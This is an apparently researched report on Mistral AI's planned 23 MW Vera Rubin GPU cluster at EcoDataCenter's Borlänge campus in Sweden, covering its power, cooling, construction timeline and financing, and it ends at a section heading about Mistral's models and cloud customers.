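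Memory is unlikely to be the main limit on inference. A trillion-parameter model stored as 4-bit numbers takes up about 500 GB, so one rack has room for about 40 copies, although the system also needs memory for each user's conversation. Output is harder to predict because a data centre produces fewer tokens in total when each user gets faster answers. The scale on Nvidia's chart for Kimi K2 Thinking goes up to 5 million tokens per second per megawatt. At a fifth of that rate, 23 MW would produce 23 million tokens per second, enough to give 230,000 people 100 tokens per second each at once. The real number could easily be several times higher or lower, but Mensch's remark about serving many businesses is credible.

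Mistral won't have all this for its own models, since Baxtel lists Microsoft as renting computing capacity from it in both France and Sweden.

### Compared with other clusters

Borlänge will be a modest cluster by 2026 standards. Nvidia is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a national AI facility with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, about four times as many as Borlänge. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026), Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 Vera Rubin chips at a campus in Narvik, in northern Norway, in addition to an earlier order there. The planned Texas campus has about 16 times as many GPUs as Borlänge, although they are from the older generation.

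The Swedish cluster will still be a large addition for Mistral. If one Rubin GPU has the computing power of 3.3 GB300s, as the rated figures suggest, the cluster's 6,500 would equal about 21,000 GB300s. That would be around one and a half times the computing power of the French cluster, for which banks financed 13,800 GB300s.

### Mistral's targets for 2027 and 2030

Mistral wants to secure 200 MW across Europe by the end of 2027, according to Linklaters. The 44 MW in France and the 23 MW in Sweden total 67 MW, about a third of the target. The 10 MW cluster planned at Digital Realty's campus near Paris would bring the total to 77 MW. BeBeez also lists a 40 MW French cluster, but this may overlap with the 44 MW already counted.

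More space in Borlänge is unlikely to close the gap in time. If Baxtel's figures are right, the first two buildings have only 1 MW left, and the third is not due until early 2028. Mistral could still meet the target if "secure" includes capacity that it has under contract but can't yet use.

The target for 2030 is five times as large. Mistral AI said in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that it planned to build up to 1 GW, or 1,000 MW. "Up to" makes this a ceiling more than a commitment, and Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that almost none of the capacity existed that August. Borlänge's 23 MW would be 2.3% of the full gigawatt.

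## How will the site be powered and cooled?

The Borlänge campus will run on electricity from the grid, with backup generators for power cuts. Liquid will carry heat away from Mistral's chips, and rooftop coolers will probably release it outdoors. EcoDataCenter also advertises cooling from the Dalälven river and a link to the town's heating plants, but there is much less evidence for either.

### From the regional grid to the racks

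Electricity will reach the site through Ellevio's regional grid station at Kvarnsveden and then the local network run by the municipal utility, Borlänge Energi. According to Baxtel, Borlänge Energi is building two substations next to the server halls to take power from Ellevio's station and lower the voltage from 145 to 10 kilovolts (kV).

Putting the substations close to the halls reduces the energy lost in cables, because the electricity stays at high voltage for more of the way. At a given power, a lower voltage means a higher current, and the energy lost in a cable rises with the square of the current. Mistral's 23 MW needs about 90 amperes in each of three conductors at 145 kV, but about 1,300 at 10 kV. Inside the buildings, further transformers reduce the voltage to a few hundred volts, and power supplies convert the electricity to the direct current that computers use.

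The permit documents support Baxtel's account in outline. Briab's *Riskutredning Sevesoverksamhet* (2026), a study of accident risks for the new permit application, describes six receiving stations with oil-cooled transformers on the full campus. Two would hold about 16 tonnes of oil each and the other four about 35 tonnes each. The two with less oil have the lowest numbers in the plan, so they are probably the pair that Baxtel describes. Baxtel is the only source for the stations' voltage and where their power comes from, and neither network company appears to have confirmed those details.

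### Reserve power

When the grid fails, batteries normally keep a data centre running until its generators start. *Bullerutredning EcoDC Borlänge* (2026), a noise study by the engineering consultancy AFRY, has the most detailed public list of the site's generators and outdoor coolers, though the layout it uses is preliminary.

| Buildings | Generators in each | Main outdoor coolers in each |
|---|---|---|
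| B1 and B2 | 8 | 24, on the roof |
| B3 | 16 | 16, on the ground |
| B4 to B11 | 20 | 48, on the roof |
| B12 and B13 | 44 | 96, on the roof |

The list helps explain why Baxtel gives the first two buildings, B1 and B2, only 12 MW of IT capacity each, since they are much smaller than most of the others. Briab assumes that the generators turn about 30% of their fuel energy into electricity, so the 2,700 MW of fuel input in the new application would produce about 800 MW, including spare capacity. That is nearly 3 MW per generator, or about 23 MW for a building with eight, which could support 12 MW of computers and their cooling with some generators to spare. AFRY doesn't name any tenants, but B1 and B2 are the buildings most likely to house Mistral's computers.

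At 30% efficiency, the 760 MW of fuel input in the existing permit would give about 230 MW of electricity, compared with 300 MW at the more usual 40%. The 230 MW is slightly less than the 250 MW of grid power that EcoDataCenter expects at launch.

The generators will run mostly for tests. EcoDataCenter plans to start each one for about an hour a month, ten months a year, with 8 to 11 running at a time. Once or twice a year, it will also run all the generators of one building together for two or three hours. The tests will take place on weekdays during the day and add up to 12 to 16 hours a year for each generator. Power cuts are much rarer. The regional grid in Borlänge last failed in 2018, for 29 minutes, according to figures AFRY got from Borlänge Energi.

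The 8,000 cubic metres of fuel storage planned for the full campus could run every generator at full power for a little over a day. Storing that much fuel brings the campus under the Seveso rules, the EU's law on major chemical accidents. It falls in the lower of the two tiers, so EcoDataCenter must notify the authorities and draw up an accident prevention programme.

### What "100% renewable" means

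EcoDataCenter promises 100% renewable electricity in Borlänge, from local hydropower and wind. Because the site is on the grid, this promise describes the electricity the company buys, and the computers may also run on electricity from other sources.

Briab describes the data centre as a grid customer. All the power stations on a grid feed into the same network, and nobody can direct one station's output to a particular customer. The campus will therefore physically get the same mix of electricity as its neighbours, unless somebody builds a private line from the hydropower station beside it. Borlänge kommun describes that station as the industrial area's own energy supply, but Fortum runs it.

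A company can still call its electricity renewable by buying and cancelling enough certificates to cover its consumption. In Europe, the owner of a renewable power plant can get one of these certificates, called a guarantee of origin, for each megawatt-hour the plant produces. The certificates are traded separately from the electricity, so they may come from a distant plant, even one in another country.

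A power purchase agreement (PPA) ties the customer more closely to a particular producer. The customer agrees to buy a certain amount of electricity for several years, at a fixed price or one set by a fixed formula, and usually gets the certificates too. The electricity still travels over the shared grid.

The climate benefit of either arrangement depends on the plant. An old hydropower station would have produced the same electricity without the new customer, who mostly takes clean power that somebody else would have bought. A PPA that helps finance a new wind farm is more likely to add clean electricity. Timing also matters. Certificates usually only have to match consumption over a year, so a data centre that runs day and night can cover calm nights with certificates from windy afternoons. Hydropower can follow demand more closely, because operators can often hold back water until customers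 need power.

EcoDataCenter has a power purchase agreement with Fortum for 10 MW of hydropower from the Dalälven river, but it is for Falun, not Borlänge. The agreement runs from 2026 to 2030, according to Baxtel. If Fortum supplies the full 10 MW all year, that is about 88 GWh, less than half of what Mistral's computers in Borlänge could use in a year.

It is unclear whether Borlänge has its own power contract. EcoDataCenter's page about the campus lists the types of power but no supplier. The company is more specific about Falun, where its page *Data Center* gives a mix of 75% hydropower and 25% wind. It could easily make similar arrangements in Borlänge, but its promise there doesn't yet show whether it will rely on a power purchase agreement (PPA), certificates alone, or both.

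### Why the racks need liquid cooling

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling system has to remove up to 227 kW from each Vera Rubin rack.

Air is poor at cooling racks this dense because it holds very little heat for its volume. If the air warmed by 15°C on its way through the rack, fans would have to move about 12.6 cubic metres every second. Water that warmed by the same amount would remove the same heat at 3.6 litres per second, because it carries about 3,500 times as much heat for its volume. Air cooling works well enough for ordinary servers, but at this density the fans would be noisy and use a lot of power, and it would still be hard to get enough air to the hottest chips.

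EcoDataCenter hasn't described the indoor cooling for Mistral's racks, but a system of this kind normally works as follows:

1. Pumps push coolant through cold plates, which are metal blocks with narrow channels that sit directly against the chips.
2. The warmed coolant flows to a heat exchanger, where it passes its heat to a second loop that serves the building. The two liquids never mix, so dirt from the larger loop can't block the narrow channels.
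3. The building loop carries the heat to coolers outside.
4. Fans in the coolers blow outdoor air across the pipes, and the cooled liquid returns to the heat exchanger.

The permit documents describe the outdoor part of the cooling system. AFRY lists the coolers, and Briab expects that each building may have 80 to 320 cubic metres of coolant containing 25–50% ethylene glycol, an antifreeze. Without it, the coolant in the rooftop pipes could freeze in winter. If B1 has 12 MW of computers, each of its 24 coolers would have to remove about 500 kW of heat.

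### Why warm water helps

A simple outdoor cooler can't make a liquid colder than the air around it. A data centre that needs colder liquid has to use chillers, which work like large refrigerators. A refrigerant absorbs heat as it evaporates, a compressor raises its pressure and temperature, and the refrigerant then releases the heat outdoors. The compressors use a lot of electricity.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that water at 45°C was cool enough for the company's Vera Rubin systems, so data centres wouldn't need chillers for them. The air in Borlänge seldom gets above 30°C, so even on a hot afternoon the air around the roof coolers would be about 15°C cooler than the water needs to be.

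The claim matters less in Borlänge than it would in Arizona, where the air can reach 45°C. A Swedish data centre could use outdoor air for cooling most of the year even if its computers needed much cooler water. In Borlänge, warm water mainly removes the need for summer chillers, which cost money to install and increase the site's peak power demand. The wider temperature gap between the water and the outdoor air also lets the fans turn more slowly, which would reduce noise for the neighbours.

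Yet EcoDataCenter plans to use chillers. Briab's figures for the full campus include about 30 tonnes of ammonia as refrigerant, and possibly about 3 tonnes of a synthetic refrigerant, R1234ze. This doesn't contradict Huang, because the application covers 13 buildings for tenants whose equipment may need colder water. Storage, network switches and batteries often depend on cooled air even where liquid cools the main chips. B3 seems to have a different system, as AFRY lists 80 condensing units for it in addition to its coolers on the ground. The documents don't make clear how much of the chiller capacity, if any, is for Mistral.

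### Cooling from the Dalälven

EcoDataCenter lists river cooling as an advantage of the site, but the current design probably does not include it. Rivers stay cool in summer, and a heat exchanger could pass the building's heat to river water without mixing that water with the building's coolant.

SMHI's *Yttrande över Avgränsningssamråd enligt miljöbalken* (2024), the weather agency's reply to an early consultation, shows that the company considered taking water from the river in 2024. SMHI asked for more information about the withdrawal and the discharge point, including whether all the water would return to the Dalälven. It also suggested that the company consider modelling how heat would spread in the river. In March 2025 SMHI told the court that its earlier comments had been considered and that it had nothing to add on hydrology.

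The later documents suggest that the site will not use river water for cooling. Nacka tingsrätt announced the first application under chapter 9 of Sweden's Environmental Code, which covers polluting activities, and the new application is under the same chapter. Taking water from a river normally comes under chapter 11. Briab says in its flood risk assessment that EcoDataCenter plans no buildings or equipment near the riverbank, and the campus is about 15 m above the water. AFRY assumed in its noise calculations that the outdoor coolers would run around the clock.

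EcoDataCenter may have dropped or postponed the idea, or it may hope to use water rights left over from the paper mill. Any limits the existing permit places on water use or temperature would be in the court's judgment of September 2025, but it is unclear whether the court set any.

Mistral's share of the heat, 23 MW, would warm a river flowing at 100 cubic metres per second by only about 0.05°C, and the Dalälven usually carries more water than that. A fully built campus producing 600 MW would warm the river by 1.4°C at the same flow, so SMHI's question about heat would be more serious.

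### Water for hot days

The roof coolers may use some water of their own. Sweco's *Dagvattenutredning inför ansökan om tillstånd enligt miljöbalken* (2026) says they may have an adiabatic function, which wets the incoming air on warm days. Some of the water evaporates, cooling the air before it reaches the pipes.

Based on experience in Falun, Sweco expects each building to discharge 500 to 3,400 cubic metres of surplus water a year. Total consumption would be higher because some water evaporates. For 13 buildings, Sweco calculates a maximum flow of 1.4 litres per second into the drains by spreading the run-off evenly over the year, but the coolers would need water mainly in warm weather. If all the run-off came in 500 warm hours, the flow would be about 25 litres per second, which is still small compared with the rainwater from a heavy storm.

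The source of the water matters more. In Falun, for example, Länsstyrelsen Dalarnas län's *Beslut* (2022), a decision by the county's permit board, requires EcoDataCenter to stop using municipal drinking water for cooling once it has permits for an alternative. EcoDataCenter hasn't said which source it would use in Borlänge. If Mistral's racks can run on water at 45°C, their coolers should rarely, if ever, need the adiabatic function.

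### Electricity use in a year

Running 23 MW of computers at full load for a year (8,760 hours) would take 201 GWh, about as much as 10,000 electrically heated Swedish houses use at 20,000 kWh each. Real consumption would be lower because computers don't always run at full load. At an average load of 80%, it would be 161 GWh.

Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add to the energy the computers use. The industry measures this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. EcoDataCenter doesn't give a PUE on its Borlänge page, but figures from elsewhere indicate the range. Google reports an average of 1.09 for its data centres, and the Uptime Institute's 2024 industry survey found an average of 1.56.

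| PUE | Total use at full load | Of which overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (Google's average) | 220 GWh | 18 GWh |
| 1.15 (illustrative) | 232 GWh | 30 GWh |
| 1.56 (industry average) | 314 GWh | 113 GWh |

A new building with liquid cooling in a cool climate should be near the top of this table. The industry average includes many old and half-empty sites. But if the 23 MW already includes cooling and other loads, the total can't exceed 201 GWh a year, whatever the PUE.

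PUE also makes liquid cooling look less efficient than it is, because the fans inside an air-cooled server count as part of the computer. Removing them saves electricity but lowers the computers' share of the total, so the ratio improves less than the electricity bill does and can even get worse.

### Reusing the heat

Nearly all of the 201 GWh would leave the computers as heat. The obvious use for it is district heating, in which a central plant heats water and pipes it to buildings across a town. The network usually needs water at 70°C or more in winter. This is hotter than the coolant leaving a rack, so a heat pump would have to raise the temperature.

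A heat pump that delivers four units of heat for each unit of electricity would need almost 8 MW of electricity to use all 23 MW of Mistral's heat, and would supply the heating network with about 31 MW. Warm-water cooling reduces the electricity needed because the heat pump doesn't have to raise the temperature as much.

The site is well placed for reusing heat from the computers because it is next to a heating plant and district heating pipes are already in place. That heat could reduce the fuel the plant burns. An earlier noise study, quoted by AFRY, suggested cutting lorry movements at the plant from two an hour to one to meet the night-time noise guideline for nearby homes. Fewer fuel deliveries would help achieve that cut, although neither company has made this point.

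EcoDataCenter mentions "integration with Borlänge Energi heating plants" but gives no quantity, price or starting date. It is unclear whether the two companies have signed a contract. The plans don't depend on one, because the outdoor coolers would have to remove the heat anyway in summer, when few people heat their homes.

EcoDataCenter already reuses heat from its Falun site, which it describes as integrated with the local utility, Falu Energi & Vatten, for heat recovery. The heat goes to district heating and drying wood pellets. Pellet drying is useful because it can continue in summer and doesn't need very hot water. In Borlänge, EcoDataCenter has named only the heating plants as an outlet for its heat, so most of the summer heat would probably go into the air.

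## Who is building it, and when will it open?

EcoDataCenter is developing the campus. ByggPartner, a regional construction company, is building the halls, and Bravida, a Nordic installation company, is fitting their electrical systems. The two buildings that Mistral will probably use should be finished around the middle of 2027. Mistral would then have about six months to get its computers running in 2027, as promised.

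### ByggPartner and the halls

ByggPartner comes from Dalarna, the county that includes Borlänge and Falun. EcoDataCenter's English-language announcements barely mention it. In the September 2025 release about the start of construction, EcoDataCenter named ByggPartner only in a photo caption, as its "construction partner". Most of what is known about the contracts comes from the Swedish reports of ByggPartner's listed parent company.

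The first order was worth just over SEK 800 million (roughly €70 million). It covers one data hall and the preparation of a second, according to ByggPartnerGruppen's *Delårsrapport 1 juli* (2025), the interim report for the third quarter. ByggPartnerGruppen and EcoDataCenter had renewed their cooperation agreement that summer with a five-year horizon. EcoDataCenter orders halls and extra work under it as needed.

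In December 2025 EcoDataCenter ordered about SEK 180 million more of installations and groundwork for the first hall from ByggPartner. ByggPartnerGruppen's *Ny order till ByggPartner befäster företagets roll i EcoDataCenters expansion* (2025) reports that the hall has a timber frame, like those in Falun. The first parts were to arrive by train that month, and work on the hall itself would start after New Year. The official construction start in September 2025, when EcoDataCenter broke ground, was therefore presumably the start of the groundwork, a few months before work on the hall was due to begin.

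ByggPartner's Borlänge order is worth SEK 800 million, compared with about SEK 300 million for a timber hall it recently agreed to build in Falun. The Borlänge order includes work for a second hall, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. Before the latest Falun order, ByggPartner had already built five timber halls there, with a combined area of about 35,000 square metres.

EcoDataCenter has kept ordering since then. ByggPartnerGruppen's *Delårsrapport 1 jan* (2026) mentions several orders for data halls in Borlänge in the first quarter of 2026, and its *Delårsrapport 1 apr* (2026) mentions more in the second. Neither report gives their value, but the second-quarter orders can't have been worth more than about SEK 1 billion, and they were probably worth less. ByggPartner took SEK 2.5 billion of orders that quarter, of which about SEK 1.5 billion was for a hospital in Gävle and a building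 for the energy company Vattenfall.

At the end of June 2026, the group still had nearly SEK 1 billion of data centre work to finish, about 15% of its SEK 6.6 billion order book. That is about as much as the first two Borlänge orders combined, even though ByggPartner had already been building for months. Unless a good part of that work is for data centres elsewhere, the later orders must have replaced much of what ByggPartner had finished.

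ByggPartner hasn't named its groundwork subcontractors or the supplier of the timber frame. Its parent company owns Dalahusgruppen, a timber-building business, but hasn't named it as the supplier.

### Bravida and the electrical work

Bravida has announced two contracts in Borlänge. In April 2026 it reported an order of about SEK 200 million for two data centres, with completion in mid-2027. In July Bravida (2026) announced a SEK 650 million order for one more, due in the first quarter of 2028. The second order looks far more expensive, at about six and a half times as much per building.

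The contracts cover different work, so the difference is weak evidence about prices. The April contract is for electricity supply, power and lighting. The July contract covers all of these plus the cooling system and industrial piping, which are major items in a building designed for liquid cooling.

No company has announced a contract to install the cooling in the first two buildings. ByggPartner may install some of it, since its SEK 180 million order includes unspecified installations in the first hall. Bravida could also get a further order.

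The buildings may also differ in size. In AFRY's preliminary layout, the third has twice as many reserve generators as each of the first two. Bravida hasn't said which building the July contract is for. As a rough illustration, if it is for the third and the cost of electrical work rises in proportion to the number of generators, this work would cost about SEK 200 million. The other SEK 450 million would be mostly for cooling and piping.

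The companies have worked together before. Bravida says it has won installation work for eight EcoDataCenter buildings in Falun and Borlänge, and had completed four of them by July 2026. The remaining four include the three in Borlänge. The other is presumably in Falun, where ByggPartner was still building two halls in autumn 2025.

Two other parts of the project are outside these contracts. Borlänge Energi is building the substations, and Mistral will install the computers.

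### Which buildings are for Mistral

Only Baxtel links Mistral to particular buildings, the first two. The contractors don't name Mistral in their announcements, but the orders they describe fit Baxtel's account. ByggPartner's first order was for one hall and preparations for another. Bravida's April contract, announced two months after Mistral's deal became public, was for two data centres due in the year Mistral plans to open.

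EcoDataCenter ordered the first hall in autumn 2025, several months before it announced Mistral as a tenant. It may have started building without a signed customer, or the two companies may already have been negotiating. Either way, the order isn't independent evidence that the hall was meant for Mistral.

No source connects Mistral with the building in Bravida's July contract. The building will be finished too late for a 2027 opening, and Mistral doesn't need it for the 23 MW that Mensch announced. Mistral could still rent space there later.

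### Construction jobs

EcoDataCenter and Bravida said in July that they aimed to recruit about 150 people to the site during the autumn. They were looking for construction engineers, project managers, electricians and industrial pipe fitters.

An earlier contract in Falun gives an idea of how many people construction might employ. ByggPartner's work there employed nearly 300, according to ByggPartnerGruppen's *ByggPartner och EcoDataCenter utvecklar samarbetet*. In Kajaani, Finland, a data centre being built in a former paper mill for the LUMI-AI supercomputer had about 115 construction workers in September 2026, with a peak of around 150 expected, LUMI reported.

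Many of the workers in Borlänge probably don't work for ByggPartner directly. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 44% higher than a year earlier, partly because of the data centres, but its workforce had grown by only 4%, most likely because it uses subcontractors. ByggPartner has said that most of the labour will be local or regional.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August–September 2024 | EcoDataCenter buys its first land at the site |
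| 4 March 2025 | The court publishes the permit application |
| Summer 2025 | EcoDataCenter and ByggPartner renew their agreement |
| 10 September 2025 | The court grants the permit |
| 24 September 2025 | EcoDataCenter breaks ground |
| By October 2025 | EcoDataCenter orders the first hall from ByggPartner |
| Early 2026 | Planned start of work on the hall itself |
| 11 February 2026 | Mistral and EcoDataCenter announce their deal |
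| 16 April 2026 | Bravida announces its contract for two data centres |
| 8 July 2026 | Bravida announces its contract for another |
| Early 2027 | Original completion date for the first data centre |
| Mid-2027 | Bravida due to finish in two data centres |
| 2027, month not given | Mistral's facility due to open |
| First quarter of 2028 | Bravida due to finish in the next data centre |

Two of the earlier dates are uncertain. Baxtel puts the land purchase in August 2024, while Roschier (2024) published its note about the deal on 9 September, a day before the council was due to vote. The parties probably reached their agreement in August. The parent company counted the first ByggPartner order among the orders for July to September 2025, but wrote in its December press release that EcoDataCenter placed it in October.

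The target year has been 2027 since the beginning. In 2024, EcoDataCenter aimed to have its first data centres ready by 2027, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EcoDataCenter plans 240MW campus in Borlänge, Sweden*. Capacity's *Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter launch Sweden AI data centre project* (2026) also used "by 2027" for Mistral's facility. That phrase could mean before the year begins, but the companies themselves promised only that the facility would open in 2027.

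### Early 2027 or mid-2027

When EcoDataCenter broke ground, it said the first data centre would be finished in early 2027. Its undated page about the site says the "first phase" will be finished by mid-2027.

The dates could refer to different buildings. If the first phase has two buildings, the first could be ready in early 2027 and the second a few months later, with no delay to either. EcoDataCenter hasn't said what the first phase includes, but two buildings would be consistent with both Baxtel's entry and Bravida's April contract.

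The Bravida contract also makes a small delay plausible. Bravida expects to finish the installations in both data centres in mid-2027 and gives no earlier date for the first. A data centre can't operate without electricity, so early 2027 now looks too optimistic for the first unless Bravida completes one building well before the other.

The construction schedule was also tight from the start. Work on the hall was due to begin after New Year 2026, so finishing in early 2027 would have left little more than a year for construction. Finishing in mid-2027 allows about 18 months.

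Neither company has announced a delay, and the change in wording alone doesn't prove there has been one. If there has, it is probably a few months. A delay of that length would not break the promise to open in 2027, but it would leave Mistral less time to set up its computers.

### Progress since July 2026

In late August 2026, W.Media described the Borlänge data centre as under construction and due for completion in 2027. That date can only apply to the first buildings, because Bravida's next building is due in 2028 and the whole campus will take years longer.

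ByggPartner's accounts are indirect evidence that construction is progressing. ByggPartnerGruppen's *Delårsrapport 1 okt* (2026) named EcoDataCenter's data halls as a strong contributor to growth in the last quarter of 2025, and the next two quarterly reports also described this work as expanding. None of the three reported a delay in Borlänge, but they were written for shareholders and cover the whole construction group, so the company would have little reason to mention a delay of a few weeks at one site.

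### From a finished building to a working cluster

Once the data centre is built, engineers have to show that it can power and cool the computers, and Mistral then has to get thousands of GPUs working together before it can run AI models there. These stages can overlap, especially if EcoDataCenter hands over one hall before the other.

Engineers start with the electrical system. They check the insulation and safety switches, then apply voltage one part at a time, from the substation through the transformers to the power supply for each row of racks. They can't do this until Borlänge Energi's substations are ready, so a hall could be finished before it has power. The utility hasn't published a date for the substations.

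Next, technicians flush dirt and metal particles out of the cooling pipes, check for leaks and fill the system with coolant. To test it under load without risking expensive computers, they connect load banks, large heaters that use as much power and give off as much heat as the computers would. A full test of a building with 12 MW of IT capacity needs up to 12 MW of load banks.

In the final test of the building, engineers run the heaters at full load and cut the grid supply to check that the reserve power takes over and that the pumps and fans keep running or restart in time. The pumps matter more here than in an older data centre because chips in a 227 kW rack overheat very quickly if the coolant stops.

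Workers can then install the racks. Mistral's cluster will likely have roughly 90 to 100, based on the estimates of its size. Each rack has to be moved into place, connected to power and coolant, and checked for leaks. This would take about five weeks at four racks a day, or four to five months at one a day. The pace depends on deliveries as well as labour.

Networking the racks is the last large job. It takes thousands of cables, and each link has to work at full speed because one bad connection can slow training across the whole cluster. Engineers test the links, run trial jobs for days or weeks and replace the parts that fail. Mistral also has to connect storage and set up its software before customers can use the cluster.

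Even if the building is finished in mid-2027, the full cluster may not be running that year. In France, Mistral needed up to seven months to get its first GB200 racks from delivery into production. If the Borlänge racks arrived at the end of June 2027 and took the full seven months, the cluster wouldn't be in production until early 2028. Mistral should be faster the second time, though, and some of the computers could start before the rest.

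The Finnish project has a similar gap in its schedule. Construction inside the mill began in January 2026, and LUMI initially aimed for "production readiness" in spring 2027, with the computers to arrive as soon as the building was complete. By September 2026, it expected the data centre to begin operating at the end of 2027. As in Borlänge, the later date may include a delay or allow time for installing the computers.

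### Will the chips arrive in time?

Nvidia said in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin hardware was in full production and that partners would sell systems from the second half of the year. If Nvidia keeps to this schedule, the hardware will have been on sale for six months to a year when the Borlänge buildings are ready. Mistral therefore doesn't need to be among the first customers, and other buyers should have found some of the early faults.

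The January statement was a forecast, though, and availability from partners doesn't mean every customer can get racks at once. Mistral is competing for them with much larger customers, including Microsoft. Neither Mistral nor EcoDataCenter has announced a delivery date for Borlänge or said whether Nvidia has reserved racks for the site.

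## Who pays for it, and who will use the capacity?

Mistral and EcoDataCenter haven't said how they will divide the €1.2 billion. Mistral will probably spend most of it on GPUs and on running them for several years in rented halls. EcoDataCenter is paying for the halls with money from its owner and lenders. Mistral plans to use the computers for its own models and for its cloud customers, which may include Microsoft.

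### What the €1.2 billion buys

The €1.2 billion works out to about €52 million per megawatt for Mistral's 23 MW. Other figures for Mistral and the site give some idea of what the total includes.

| What the money is for | Amount | Capacity | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's project in Borlänge | €1.2 billion | 23 MW | €52 million |
| Mistral's data centres in France and Sweden | €4 billion | 200 MW | €20 million |
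| Loan for Mistral's GPUs near Paris | about €710 million | 44 MW | €16 million |
| Announced contracts for the first two buildings in Borlänge | about €105 million | 24 MW | €4 million |

The last row comes closest to a price for the buildings alone. It is the total of the contracts that ByggPartner and Bravida have announced, about SEK 1.2 billion. The real cost will be higher, because this total leaves out much of the second hall, most of the cooling, and ByggPartner's later orders, whose value is unknown. Even at three times this total, the buildings would cost about €13 million per megawatt, a quarter of the Borlänge figure.

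Rent alone doesn't explain the total either. Kritik Bakis' *The Data Centers Have Arrived at the Edge of the Arctic Circle*, a copy of a March 2026 WIRED article, reports that Mistral said it would lease $1.4 billion worth of infrastructure. If all of that were rent over ten years, EcoDataCenter would receive €120 million a year and earn back even the tripled building cost in under three years, which few landlords manage.

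The sum makes more sense if it includes the GPUs. If the buildings cost €105 million to €315 million, roughly €900 million to €1.1 billion remains, or about €140,000 to €170,000 for each of 6,500 GPUs. That is around three times what the banks lent per GPU in France. A Vera Rubin GPU should cost more than the older ones there, since it is rated at 3.3 times the performance, and the French loan may not have covered the full price. Networks, storage and several years of rent probably account for some of the rest. Electricity would cost much less, at about €10 million a year for 23 MW at full load and an illustrative price of €50 per megawatt-hour.

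So €1.2 billion is most likely the total for equipping the site and using it for several years, with Mistral paying most of it, though this is an inference from incomplete figures. It is also hard to reconcile with Mistral's wider plans. VentureBeat (2026) reported the €4 billion for France and Sweden from Mistral's first conference, in May. Subtracting Borlänge leaves €2.8 billion for the other 177 MW, or €16 million per megawatt, less than a third of the Swedish rate. Newer chips could explain part of the gap. Mistral may also have calculated the two totals differently, for example by including future rent in only one.

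The €1.2 billion could instead cover more than 23 MW. At €20 million per megawatt, it would pay for 60 MW, but no source reports that Mistral has reserved that much in Borlänge.

### EcoDataCenter's money

EcoDataCenter secured financing before it announced Mistral as a tenant. In September 2025 it borrowed €600 million from Deutsche Bank's private credit and infrastructure business to expand in Falun and Borlänge, according to Chen's *EcoDataCenter expands AI data and cloud growth in Sweden* (2025). Michelson, the chief executive, said the loan gave the company about two years of funding. The money would last until roughly September 2027, a few months after the first two buildings in Borlänge should be finished.

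The rest comes mainly from Areim, the property investor that owns most of EcoDataCenter. Together the two companies had raised about €1.8 billion since 2023, of which €1.2 billion came from sources other than the Deutsche Bank loan. The Mistral announcement also gives a figure of €1.2 billion, but this is a coincidence, since EcoDataCenter and Areim had raised their money months earlier.

The €1.8 billion also has to pay for Falun, where EcoDataCenter expects to finish most of its building work by 2027. EcoDataCenter will therefore probably have to raise more money to complete a 250 MW campus in Borlänge. Long leases make it easier to borrow because lenders can see where the repayments will come from, so Mistral's rent may matter more to EcoDataCenter than 23 MW would suggest.

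### Mistral's money

Mistral had much less capital when it agreed to the Swedish project than it has now. Its latest share sale at the time, led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, had raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. The Borlänge total was about 70% of that.

In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion in its Series D round, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round with the American investor PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish firm EQT manages. According to Uffindell's *Mistral raises €3bn to scale sovereign AI infrastructure* (2026), Mistral plans to spend the money on research, computing capacity for training, infrastructure and international growth. Borlänge could fit most of those purposes. Even if Mistral had to pay the full €1.2 billion at once, 40% of the new money would cover it.

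Mistral is unlikely to pay that way, because rent and electricity fall due over years and it has already borrowed to pay for GPUs in France.

### The loan for the French GPUs

In March 2026 seven banks lent Mistral $830 million for 13,800 GB300 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. The lenders were Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, MUFG and Natixis. Mistral took out the loan a month after the Borlänge announcement, but none of the money is for Sweden.

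Linklaters describes the loan as the first "limited recourse" financing of GPUs in Europe. This means the banks rely mainly on the income and assets of one project for repayment and can make only certain agreed claims on the company behind it, whereas an ordinary company loan lets them claim repayment from everything the borrower owns. Usually the company sets up a subsidiary that owns the equipment, signs the contracts and takes out the loan. If the project fails, the banks can seize the equipment, but most of the parent company's other assets are protected.

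Banks have long financed power stations and toll roads this way. GPUs are harder to finance because they lose value each time Nvidia releases a better generation. The borrower therefore has to repay the debt on a GPU cluster within a few years, whereas a toll road may still earn money after 30. So the lenders need to believe that somebody will pay to use the computers from the start.

The French loan comes to about $60,000 per GPU, and covers installation, operation and maintenance. If Mistral borrowed the same amount per GPU for 6,500 GPUs in Borlänge, the loan would be about $390 million (€330 million). It could perhaps borrow more, since Vera Rubin racks should be worth more as security. Mistral hasn't announced a loan for the Swedish site.

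### Did the French site open late?

The loan was for a cluster due to start operating in the second quarter of 2026, and accounts of its progress conflict. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, said in May that the site had been training models since early that year. Techzine also described it as operational. But around June, NVIDIA wrote that Mistral "is building" a new 44 MW data centre.

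Both can be true if Mistral started using its first racks while it was still installing others. The timeline on Mistral AI's cloud page fits this, with GB300 equipment arriving in December 2025 and the older GB200 racks in production by February 2026. The full cluster may therefore have been late, but the site was in use before the second quarter began.

Sources differ more clearly on the date for a second French site. VentureBeat gave the third quarter of 2026 for a 10 MW inference centre at Les Ulis, while Techzine put the second site in 2027. Some reports of a delay may be about this site. AI Directory gives the second quarter of 2026 as the target for Borlänge, but that looks like a date for one of the French projects.

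Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, has also reportedly left Mistral's French project, but the evidence is weak. In February BeBeez listed it as a partner alongside Eclairion, which worked with Mistral on the Bruyères-le-Châtel site. Three months later VentureBeat mentioned only Eclairion. Fluidstack may have left by then, or VentureBeat may simply have omitted it. Neither Fluidstack nor Eclairion has a known role in Borlänge.

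### Mistral's own models and its cloud customers

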